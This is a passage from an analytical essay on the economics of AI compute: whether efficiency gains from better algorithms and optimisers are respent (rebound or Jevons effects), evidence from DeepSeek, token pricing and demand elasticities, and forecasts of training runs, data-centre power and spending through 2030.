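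Forethought thinks $\rho$ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that software progress could be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year, with no new hardware. Ho thinks compute will hold research back more than Forethought does, partly because models like this one leave out the gains from larger training runs. He puts the chance of a jump that size at about 15%.

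Both forecasts concern explosive acceleration, which is much harder to achieve than continued progress. Even with $\rho = -0.4$, ten times as much research labour would more than double the speed of progress on the same chips, at least until good ideas became harder to find.

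## Why saved compute is spent again

Better algorithms and data keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs, yet developers keep buying more of it. According to premise 4, they put the compute that a better method saves into more training or more use. Economists call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox if it exceeds the saving and total consumption rises. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that coal consumption had risen sharply after the Watt steam engine made coal use more efficient.

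### How much compute a developer buys

Suppose a developer buys $C$ units of compute at a price $p$ each. Better methods make every unit worth $e$ of the old ones, so the developer gets the capability that $eC$ units would once have given. If that capability is worth $V(eC)$, the developer should keep buying until the last unit adds only as much value as it costs:

$$e\,V'(eC) = p$$

The answer depends on the shape of $V$. In the table, $v$, $V_0$ and $K$ are constants.

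| What capability is worth | Compute bought | Effect of a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed target, $eC = K$ | $K/e$ | Falls by 90% |
| $v\ln(eC)$ | $v/p$ | No change |
| $v(eC)^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 | $(\gamma v e^{\gamma}/p)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ | Rises 1.8x if $\gamma = 0.2$, 10x if $\gamma = 0.5$ |
| $V_0 - v(eC)^{-\alpha}$ | $(\alpha v e^{-\alpha}/p)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ | Falls by 10% if $\alpha = 0.05$, 19% if $\alpha = 0.1$ |

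If value is logarithmic in effective compute, greater efficiency doesn't change how much compute a developer buys, because it adds the same bonus, $v\ln e$, at every level of purchases. If value grows as a power $\gamma$ of effective compute, purchases rise with an elasticity of $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the percentage increase for each 1% gain in efficiency. If value is linear in a loss that follows a power law with exponent $\alpha$, purchases fall, but only with an elasticity of $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a tenfold efficiency gain would let a developer reach the old loss with 90% less compute, but the developer cuts purchases by only 19%, so the rebound offsets 79% of the potential saving.

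Which shape is realistic depends on how much people will pay for better models. On the combined benchmark scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 28 times as much training compute. If every lead of that size doubled a model's value, $\gamma$ would be $\ln 2/\ln 28$, or about 0.21, and a tenfold efficiency gain would raise purchases by about 80%. If each lead instead multiplied the value by five, the same efficiency gain would raise purchases more than eightfold. Nobody has measured this relationship, and it probably differs between tasks such as writing software and sorting invoices.

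The derivation does not require a non-convex loss. Estimating an average from a poll is a convex problem in which the error falls with the number of interviews, with an exponent of 0.5. If each interview became as informative as ten, a pollster could keep the same error with 90% fewer interviews. But a pollster who valued each equal reduction in error equally would cut only 54%, and one who valued each halving of the error equally (logarithmic value) would cut none. Saved compute is spent again because returns diminish slowly and people still value the improvement. A hard search could contribute by lowering the exponent, but convex models produce low exponents too.

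The model also has a fixed chip price. If every developer wants more chips and factories can't make them, efficiency gains raise the price first and the number of chips only later.

### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 investors bet heavily against premise 4. DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, and reported spending only about $6 million. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, a loss of nearly $600 billion and the largest in one day for any US company (NBC DFW, *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*). *Did everyone forget about DeepSeek?* (englundmacro, 2026) quotes a widely read post by the entrepreneur Jeffrey Emanuel, who thought DeepSeek's efficiency suggested that the industry was "massively overprovisioning compute resources". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, drew the opposite conclusion. In a post from the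 day of the crash, reproduced by Fortune (2025), he wrote "Jevons paradox strikes again!" and predicted that the use of AI would skyrocket.

The cuts investors feared did not happen. A year later, analysts expected Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet to invest roughly $475 billion in 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*.

The growth in spending is strong evidence against the forecast that cheaper models would soon shrink spending, but weaker evidence that efficiency caused the growth. IT Brew (2025) reports that Microsoft's quarterly capital spending rose from $20 billion to $22.6 billion in the results it announced two days after the crash, but that quarter had ended before R1 came out. Microsoft had already set aside $80 billion for AI in its financial year, according to Bizcommunity's *Microsoft, Meta CEOs defend AI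 spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world*. Microsoft also sells computing capacity, so Nadella had an interest in telling investors that demand would grow.

Part of the shock came from comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with Microsoft's $80 billion, though the two figures cover different things. DeepSeek's figure matches the 2.8 million chip-hours that went into DeepSeek-V3, the model beneath R1, priced at $2 an hour. It therefore seems to cover one final training run and none of the research before it. Microsoft's figure was for a year of data centres serving many products and customers. Epoch AI also argues that DeepSeek's saving continued a long-running trend. A developer who had planned around that trend had no reason to cancel orders, so the episode is mostly evidence of how investors react to news of an efficiency gain.

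Epoch AI distinguishes compute savings that make the largest runs more rewarding from those that mainly let more developers catch up. It puts DeepSeek-V3's changes to attention and mixture of experts in the first group, since they should still help at unprecedented scales. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, mostly helps developers catch up. The distinction seems useful for premise 4, because a developer who only wants to match an existing model is close to the fixed-target case and has little use for the leftover compute.

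### What happened when computers got cheaper

Epoch AI expects a strong rebound in AI but doesn't base this on the Jevons paradox. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use, because the rebound offsets only part of the savings. The size of the rebound varies by market. Better fuel economy in cars has mostly cut costs without leading to much extra driving, while more efficient use of water has often increased consumption.

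The history of computing is a closer comparison. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. American spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP, and computing hardware now accounts for about 0.6%. Epoch AI attributes the decline to saturation. Someone without a mobile phone may spend a lot to get one, but a second phone is nearly useless. Demand for AI could saturate in the same way once everyone has a good enough assistant.

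Epoch AI thinks AI could be an exception because it may replace labour. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, so if businesses eventually spent as much on compute as they now spend on workers, computing's share would rise a hundredfold. That is possible, but it depends on AI being able to do most jobs, and it isn't evidence that developers respend their savings today.

### Cheaper answers and a more expensive frontier

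If developers had stopped at a fixed capability, the cost of using the best model would have fallen along with the cost of using weaker ones. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both in *The Price of Progress*. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. The table covers models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

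| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x | 2.4x to 11.5x | 53 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x | 5.3x to 25.9x | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7x | 0.7x to 32x | 13 |

The interval for SWE-bench is so wide that the price may not have fallen at all. Prices fell fastest for the best models, by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7 a year in the lowest.

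Some of this came from competition and cheaper hardware. Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which leave less room for profit because anyone can host them, and then removed the gains from better chips. They attribute the remaining improvement, about 3x a year, to algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that this is close to the rate for pre-training. Serving and training seem to have become more efficient at similar speeds, so both free up compute that can be used again.

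Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model on these benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year, as larger models and longer reasoning used up the savings. If the cost of matching last year's best score falls fivefold while the cost of running the record holder triples, the new record holder costs 15 times as much to run as the cheapest model that matches the old record. With a tenfold fall and an 18-fold rise, it costs 180 times as much.

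More spending per answer also explains part of the progress. On GPQA-Diamond, adjusting for the cost of each run roughly halved the estimated rate of improvement. The adjustment made much less difference on the mathematics benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues think this may be because reinforcement learning improved the models without making each answer more expensive.

These results fit poorly with a fixed capability target, but they don't measure how much compute anyone bought. The trend for record holders is based on five to seven models per benchmark. A developer can offer a very expensive model that hardly anyone uses, so total compute use depends on how much people use each model.

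### How users respond to lower prices

The derivation gives a simple test for users as well. If efficiency gains reach them as lower prices, the price of effective compute is $p/e$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which use of effective compute rises when that price falls by 1%. The physical compute needed then changes as

$$C \propto e^{\,\varepsilon - 1}$$

and it rises only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than one. At 1.1, a tenfold gain would raise the compute needed by about a quarter. At 0.5, the same gain would cut it by about two-thirds.

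*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated short-run price elasticities just above one and concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox. It compared companies selling access to the same open model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, so differences in model quality couldn't distort the result. But when one company cuts its price, some of its new business comes from competitors, so total demand must respond less than demand for a single seller. This puts the overall short-run elasticity below one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found demand inelastic overall, although total use of some very cheap models rose sharply.

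*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. Spending must therefore have risen to about 2.75 times its earlier level. If lower prices caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 2.5. That is surely too high, because demand would have grown even at constant prices. Models improved during the year, and agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use many more tokens per request.

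Users also spend some of the savings on better models. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes a later version of the OpenRouter research in which the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 on a capability index in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year. A firm that upgrades as prices fall isn't aiming at a fixed capability, though it may not need a frontier model either.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a higher elasticity of 1.42, which deserves little weight here. The figure comes from halving the price in a simulated market, so it reflects the simulation's assumptions rather than the behaviour of actual buyers.

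#### Training and serving

The split of compute between training and serving limits how much a better optimiser could save. Serving a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on one, so serving uses more compute than the final training run once the model has processed over three tokens for users for every training token. For Chinchilla, that threshold would be 4.2 trillion tokens.

Estimates of the split vary widely. Serving made up about 26% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and Anthropic's share in early 2026 was at most about the same. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts inference at 60–70% of all AI electricity use in 2024 and gives a projection of about two-thirds by 2026. These second-hand figures may not be comparable with each other, since together they imply almost no change. Some of the gap between the two developers and the industry as a whole is expected, because leading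 developers do far more research than the many companies that only run models.

If a new optimiser halved all the compute used for research and training, and developers respent none of the savings, total use would fall by 37% if serving made up 26% of the total, but by less than 18% if serving made up 65%. Developers can also respend savings from one activity on the other. They can use freed training chips to answer more requests, or train a small model for longer so that each answer takes less compute.

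### The case that demand is mostly waste

Trask draws the opposite conclusion from falling costs. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the compute, he reasons, 90% of the compute in the old method was waste. If another method cuts compute tenfold again, 99% of the original was waste. Developers tolerated the waste because they were in a race. A company that could train a model in eight months for $10 million may sensibly spend $100 million to train it in three and be first, since top researchers, investors and customers all favour the leader.

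He expects this to change as compute becomes scarce. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which he takes as an early sign. He compares the situation to a household that buys a bigger furnace every year until someone notices that the windows are open. New chips take months to install, but a company can adopt new software the day after someone publishes it, so demand for compute could collapse suddenly.

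Trask looks for the remaining waste in three places:

- A dense model uses all its weights for every token, like a librarian who reads the whole library to answer a question about chess. Using only the relevant weights might save a factor of 4,000 to 39 million.
- Networks have to discover how knowledge is organised while they learn it, which takes far more weights than the finished model needs. He puts this at 10x to 40x.
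- Developers retrain models from scratch to add knowledge. A small, stable "cognitive core" that looks up facts elsewhere could remove most training, which he takes to be five-sevenths of compute spending at the leading companies.

Multiplying these gives a total saving of 140,000 to 5.46 billion times. The range is so wide mainly because Trask bases the first factor on the number of books in libraries and pages in books. Those figures multiply to about 190,000 to 780 million, and he doesn't explain how he gets from that range to a first factor of 4,000 to 39 million. He says the estimate is intuition. Mixture-of-experts models already use fewer weights per token, but their measured gains are only about 2x to 20x.

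His opening example holds up better. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained GPT-2 for $20 in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines nanochat, a later project that matches GPT-2 at a six-hundredth of the original training cost. Over roughly seven years, the cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. The saving is large, but developers didn't respond by using less compute overall.

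Trask claims that researchers use compute because they have it, and sceptics drew much the same lesson from the DAWNBench contest in 2018. Trask adds that researchers adapted their algorithms to suit GPUs, accepting methods that learn less from each example. DeepSeek gives the argument some support. According to Sherwood News, export controls denied the company the most powerful chips, so it used a small cluster of older ones. Developers with limited compute do seem to find savings that well-supplied developers neglect.

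All of this is about how large $e$ could become, which is a separate question from what developers do afterwards. Suppose Trask's lower estimate is right and compute becomes 140,000 times as effective. With a fixed capability target, developers need almost none of their chips. With logarithmic value they buy as many as before. If value is linear in loss and $\alpha$ is 0.1, purchases fall by about two-thirds. That would be a disaster for chip makers, but nothing like a 140,000-fold collapse. (No formula fitted to today's models is likely to hold over such a jump, of course.)

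Trask's explanation for the waste also makes it more likely that saved compute will be used again. Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth $P$, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined effective compute. Each does best by spending $P/4$. If both adopt a method ten times as efficient, the factor cancels out of the shares and both still spend $P/4$. Trask writes that a tenfold efficiency gain makes compute ten times as productive, which is normally a reason to buy more of it. Demand for compute will collapse only if the race ends or better models stop being worth much.

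### Telling rebound from waste

The rental price of existing chips would be better evidence on this disagreement than total spending, which rises if efficiency makes compute more attractive but also if demand grows for unrelated reasons. For a few months after an efficiency gain, the stock of chips is nearly fixed, so the rent should follow the value of an additional chip-hour. A tenfold gain would leave that value unchanged if value grows as the logarithm of effective compute, and roughly triple it if value grows as the square root. If value is linear in loss, with $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of an additional chip-hour would fall by about 21%. If users wanted only a fixed capability, nine chips in ten would stand idle and rents would collapse. Newer chips push down the rent of older ones anyway, so any change in rent has to be compared with the earlier trend.

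Developers' records would show where the saved chip-hours went. Larger runs, more experiments or more requests from users would support premise 4. Cancelled orders and idle chips while revenue was still growing would support Trask. The best test would compare developers that adopted a compute-saving method early with similar ones that adopted it late, since both would face the same growth in demand. No such comparison appears to exist, partly because companies keep these records private.

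Even compute that users clearly buy may achieve little. Rogelberg describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employees use more AI because their employers reward it. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per month. If Uber's staff get as much done under the cap, much of the earlier use was waste, even though it looked like a rebound in the sales figures. A drop in output would mean the extra use had been productive. Such caps are probably the closest thing to an experiment that anyone outside the AI companies will see.

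## What this means for projections of hardware and data centres

Forecasters of AI hardware rarely mention optimisers. Most start from the electricity, chips or money that will be available and work out how large a training run these could support, giving little weight to how well the run uses its operations. A better optimiser therefore changes what a projected run could achieve, but changes the projected number of chips only if it leads developers to buy fewer.

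### The largest run the world could support in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing about 4x a year and examined whether that pace could continue until 2030. If it did, the largest run of 2030 would take about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. The table shows the largest run each resource would allow, with 80% intervals.

| Resource | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
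|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Latency | Chips and networks like today's | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

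Epoch AI estimated the power needed for the 2030 run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which took about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and supporting hardware, that cluster needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much arithmetic per joule, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to roughly 200 times Llama's, or about 6 GW.

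The estimate of supply is more sensitive to its assumptions. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, and growth of 15% a year would bring this to 90 GW by 2030. Websites, cloud computing and other ordinary uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assumed that the best-supplied company would have a third of this and use 80% of its share for one training run, which gives 8 GW. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, it would reach only 71 GW, leaving 11 GW for AI.

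None of these steps includes a measure of how efficiently a model learns. Optimisation affects them through three quantities: the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, which converts a stock of data into a run size; the batch size, on which the latency limit depends; and the length of the run.

Run length depends on software progress in a slightly surprising way. Suppose a developer has to release a model on a fixed date and can't change its chips or methods once training starts. An earlier start gives a longer run, but with older chips, older methods and a smaller budget. If the effective compute a developer can buy grows by a factor $G$ a year, a run of $t$ years achieves an amount proportional to

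$$t\,G^{-t}$$

which is largest when $t = 1/\ln G$. If compute per dollar improves 1.4x a year, spending grows 2.5x and software improves 3x, then $G$ is 10.5 and the best length is about 5 months. With software progress of 10x a year it falls to 3.4 months, and with none it rises to 9.6. Rapid progress in training methods is therefore a reason to run each cluster for less time, which makes the largest run smaller in FLOP.

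Epoch AI thought such a run would need a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and left open whether anyone would pay for the run. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, again concludes that the trends can probably continue. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research as the most credible causes of a departure from those trends.

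### Electricity and spending forecasts

*Energy and AI*, published by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in April 2025, estimates that all data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. It projects that they will consume about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average draw of 108 GW. This is growth of 15% a year, the same rate that Epoch AI used for American capacity.

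In the IEA's base case, data centres use about 1,200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2035. In its high-efficiency case, better software, hardware and buildings reduce this to about 970. The high-efficiency case assumes that greater efficiency doesn't increase demand for AI services. It also combines many kinds of efficiency, so we can't tell from it how a better optimiser alone would affect consumption.

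Other forecasts extrapolate the growth of spending or of the largest clusters. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a 2025 forecast by Epoch AI in which the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 has 2 million chips, costs $200 billion and needs 9 GW. Such forecasts don't mention optimisation efficiency, but it affected the trends they extend. Training compute grew while software was improving, so the trend already includes any effect of efficiency gains on purchases, whether they reduced or increased them. A forecaster should adjust for better optimisers only if they improve efficiency faster or slower than in the past. Subtracting all expected efficiency gains from an extrapolated trend would count some of them twice.

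### The build-out in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. As of July 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which was released a year earlier and used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, so the record grew about 4x a year between the two releases.

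There seems to be no public estimate of training compute for any closed frontier model released in 2026. Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, launched in September, estimates the total compute capacity of five leading developers, but not how much they used to train any one model. Any 5x growth rate given for 2026 is therefore extrapolated from the earlier trend.

Data centres are easier to observe because satellites can photograph them. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power (the power available to the computing hardware). Colossus 2, which led in September, was second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third with 824 MW. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so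 the order of the top two could easily be wrong.

| Quantity | Recent level | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 5x a year since 2020 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | | 2.5x a year since 2024, after about 6x in 2023 |
| Largest site by computing capacity | 1.5 million H100 equivalents | Doubles every 7 months |
| Largest site by power | 1,037 MW | Doubles every 10 months |
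| Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4x a year |
| US investment in AI computing infrastructure | 1.4% of GDP in early 2026 | Doubled from 0.7% during the AI boom |

Sites under construction suggest that the power record will grow more slowly. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 GW by then. Companies could still expand their plans, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, which leaves little time to add another before then.

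Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's count after first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by these four companies and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they would need savings, debt or new investors to keep expanding. The same page estimates that AI draws tens of gigawatts of electricity worldwide, comparable to New York state.

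### How far an optimiser moves a forecast

If compute grows by a factor $r$ a year, a one-time efficiency gain of $g$ is worth

$$\frac{\ln g}{\ln r}\ \text{years of growth}$$

When compute grows 5x a year, a 2x gain equals only about five months of growth, but it equals much more when compute grows slowly. The last column below uses 1.4x a year, about the rate at which compute per dollar improves, to show roughly what would happen if budgets stopped growing.

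| One-time gain | Compute grows 5x a year | 2.5x a year | 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 3 weeks | 5 weeks | 3.4 months |
| 2x | 5 months | 9 months | 2.1 years |
| 10x | 17 months | 2.5 years | 6.8 years |

For someone forecasting capability, these months are how much earlier a given result arrives. For someone forecasting hardware, they could be a delay, because a developer with a fixed schedule of capability targets could buy each generation of chips that much later. If developers put all the savings back into compute, the hardware forecast doesn't change.

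Uncertainty about the growth rate soon affects projections more than the optimiser does. Epoch AI's interval for that rate is 4x to 6x a year. Projections from the two ends differ by more than a factor of two after 21 months and by a factor of nearly 60 after ten years.

A better exponent gives a lead that keeps growing. With an exponent of 0.11 instead of 0.10, each year of compute growth achieves as much as 1.1 years would have. The lead is a little over a month after one year, about five months after four years, and a full year after ten. If compute grows 5x a year, a 2x gain with an unchanged exponent is worth more than the better exponent for the first four years or so, and less after that. If compute grew only 1.4x a year, the better exponent would take about 20 years to match the 2x gain. The faster compute grows and the longer that growth lasts, the more an optimiser with a better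 exponent is worth relative to one that offers an immediate gain.

### An earlier forecast of a slowdown

In 2022, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in the compute used for deep learning would soon have to slow because training was expensive, AI chips were in short supply, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. It expected better hardware and algorithms to make up for only part of the slowdown, and advised governments to develop talented researchers instead of just outspending rivals on compute.

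CSET was right that training compute couldn't keep doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI reported in 2018, which is about 11.5x a year. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took some 1,600 times as much five years later, which is growth of a little over 4x a year. At the older rate, the increase would have been more than 200,000-fold.

Developers kept scaling up compute, although CSET had expected them to turn away from it. The obstacles CSET identified were all real, but companies overcame them by spending more. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Better optimisers can't explain much of this, since AdamW remained the usual choice for most of the period. CSET was mainly wrong about money. A forecast that training will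 become too expensive is partly a forecast of AI revenue, which is hard to predict.

### A slowdown after 2028

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, makes a more explicit version of the argument from cost. He compares the systems used to train frontier models:

| Year | System | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | $7 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $1 \times 10^{20}$ |
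| 2026 | 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ |

This is growth of about 3.55x a year, mostly from bigger budgets. The cost of a training system was rising 2.35x a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become far more useful by then. Once budgets stop growing, compute will grow only as fast as compute per dollar improves, which is 1.4x a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

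His figure for 2026 implies 1.1 million H100 equivalents, which is close to Epoch AI's June 2026 projection that Abilene would reach about 1.0 million by November.

Nesov also expects text to run out. The sparse mixture-of-experts models that now save compute need more tokens for each active parameter. He estimates that 240 tokens per active parameter would be compute-optimal for a model that uses one thirty-second of its weights per token, 12 times the usual 20. A run of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP in 2028 would then need 1,400 trillion tokens. If developers had 100 trillion good tokens, they would have to use each about 14 times. In an earlier experiment, up to about five passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, and up to 15 were still somewhat useful.

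Reinforcement learning might not fill the gap. Nesov cites a study in which reasoning models did better than their base models when each had a few attempts at a problem, but worse when each had many, with the crossover between 8 and 400 attempts. This suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Khatri and colleagues later published scaling curves with higher ceilings for larger models, which makes continued gains more likely, but developers would still need to scale up the model.

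#### Replies to the cost argument

One commenter replied that Nesov's estimate of 1.4x a year was too low because it held chip makers' profit margins fixed, and those margins should shrink if investment stopped growing. The commenter multiplied 1.3x growth in chip production by 1.2x hardware improvement to get 1.56x a year, at which rate another 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years instead of 22. Nesov answered that removing the margins could cut the cost of a system by at most about 60%, and only once, which would shorten the time by less than three years.

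Another commenter accepted the slowdown but expected a delay before it affected progress. Developers take time to learn how to use a much larger cluster, so if compute growth slowed sharply in 2029, progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

The argument depends most on the condition that AI doesn't become a transformative commercial success. An August 2026 Epoch AI study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier developers, but this doesn't settle whether it will become one in later years. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Two more years of growth at 77% a year would take it to about $3 trillion, and justifying that would require revenue from a large part of the economy.

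### Slowdowns that money can't quickly fix

Training compute can't indefinitely grow faster than the supply of chips. If the compute used by the largest training run grows 5x a year and the computing power of new chips grows 2.5x, the largest run's share of the world's AI compute doubles every year. If that share started at 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years.

Leading developers still have room to take a larger share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of it in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If their combined compute grew 4x a year while the world's grew 2.5x, their share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. They would have to slow down well before that unless chip production accelerated. This suggests roughly the same date as Nesov's argument, but because of a shortage of chips instead of funding.

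Memory is one reason chip production can't grow arbitrarily fast. AI chips need stacks of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging to combine the memory with the processor. In 2024 Epoch AI cited a forecast that production of this memory would grow 45% a year until 2028, and expected AI chip output to grow 30–100% a year. Actual growth fits that range. If each year's new chips are 44% faster than the last year's, 2.5x annual growth in computing power means selling about 74% more chips each year.

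Longer training runs will also stop contributing to compute growth. Epoch AI found that frontier training runs have become 1.4x longer each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027, but it could be any time from 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, unless developers added chips faster.

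This fits with Ord's expectation of "appreciable slowing in 2027+", mentioned in a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. His own argument is that the cheap early increases in compute for reinforcement learning are nearly over. Because the two reasons are independent, together they make some slowing around 2027 more plausible, although neither shows how much to expect.

Epoch AI's argument that scaling would slow because larger clusters take longer to build has become weaker. It expected Meta's Hyperion site, its example, to pass 1.5 GW only in late 2029 or 2030. In the November 2026 ranking, Hyperion reaches 1.632 GW in 2028. Sites of this size are evidently going up faster than Epoch AI expected, though still not as fast as the first Colossus, which xAI built in 122 days.

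### The case for repeated doublings

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that one-time gains will never be enough. He separates the work a model requires, which he calls logical compute, from the energy needed to carry it out:

$$\text{energy} = \frac{\text{logical compute}}{\text{efficiency}}$$

Loss falls as a small power of logical compute, so equal improvements need ever larger multiples of it. If power use stays constant, those multiples have to come from efficiency. Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, worked out how long this takes. Suppose efficiency doubles $\gamma$ times a year and the scaling exponent is $\kappa$. After $t$ years, the loss relative to its starting value is

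$$R(t) = \left(1 + \frac{2^{\gamma t} - 1}{\gamma \ln 2}\right)^{-\kappa}$$

With $\kappa = 0.048$, cutting the loss by 32% takes about 3,000 times the original compute. With no efficiency gains, a cluster that needed one year for the original training would need about 3,000 years. If efficiency doubles every two years, as in Moore's law, the same cut takes about 20 years. If efficiency doubles every six months, the cut takes six years.

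The formula is correct, but "requires" applies only if power is held constant. So far nobody has held it constant, and the largest site's power has been doubling every ten months. Efficiency doublings become essential only once power and budgets stop growing, and then Lu's and Nesov's models give nearly the same result. If compute per dollar improves 1.4x a year, it doubles about every two years, which is close to Lu's slowest example.

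Lu divides efficiency into gains from chips, lower-precision arithmetic, architecture and systems, and better optimisers don't clearly belong to any of these categories. An optimiser that needs half as many tokens halves the logical compute needed for a given loss but doesn't change the energy per operation. It could still count towards the doublings that Lu thinks necessary, but only if similar improvements continued. One such doubling would cover two years at the pace of Moore's law, or six months at Lu's faster rate.

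### Which limits a better optimiser would ease

Suppose a new optimiser halved the compute needed for any given capability, and developers kept their capability targets unchanged.

| Limit | Without the optimiser | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a 2030 training system, on Nesov's trend | $770 billion | $385 billion |
| Power for Epoch AI's 2030 run | 6 GW | 3 GW |
| Chips for that run, over six months | 16 million H100 equivalents | 8 million |
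| Text for Nesov's 2028 run | 1,400 trillion tokens | 700 trillion, if the whole saving is in tokens |
| Longest worthwhile run | About 9 months | No longer, and shorter if methods keep improving faster |

At Nesov's growth rate of 2.35x a year, the cost of a system would return to its old level in only about ten months. The power saving could matter more in practice. With cooling and other overheads included, a 6 GW run needs more than two sites the size of Fairwater, while a 3 GW run needs little more than one.

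The saving in text could last longer, because the supply of good text grows slowly. Developers would need to use 100 trillion tokens seven times instead of 14, which is much closer to the range where repetition does little harm. But this saving requires an optimiser that lets models learn more from each token. One that only allows larger batches, as the Gauss-Newton method does in small experiments, would ease the latency limit but not the shortage of text.

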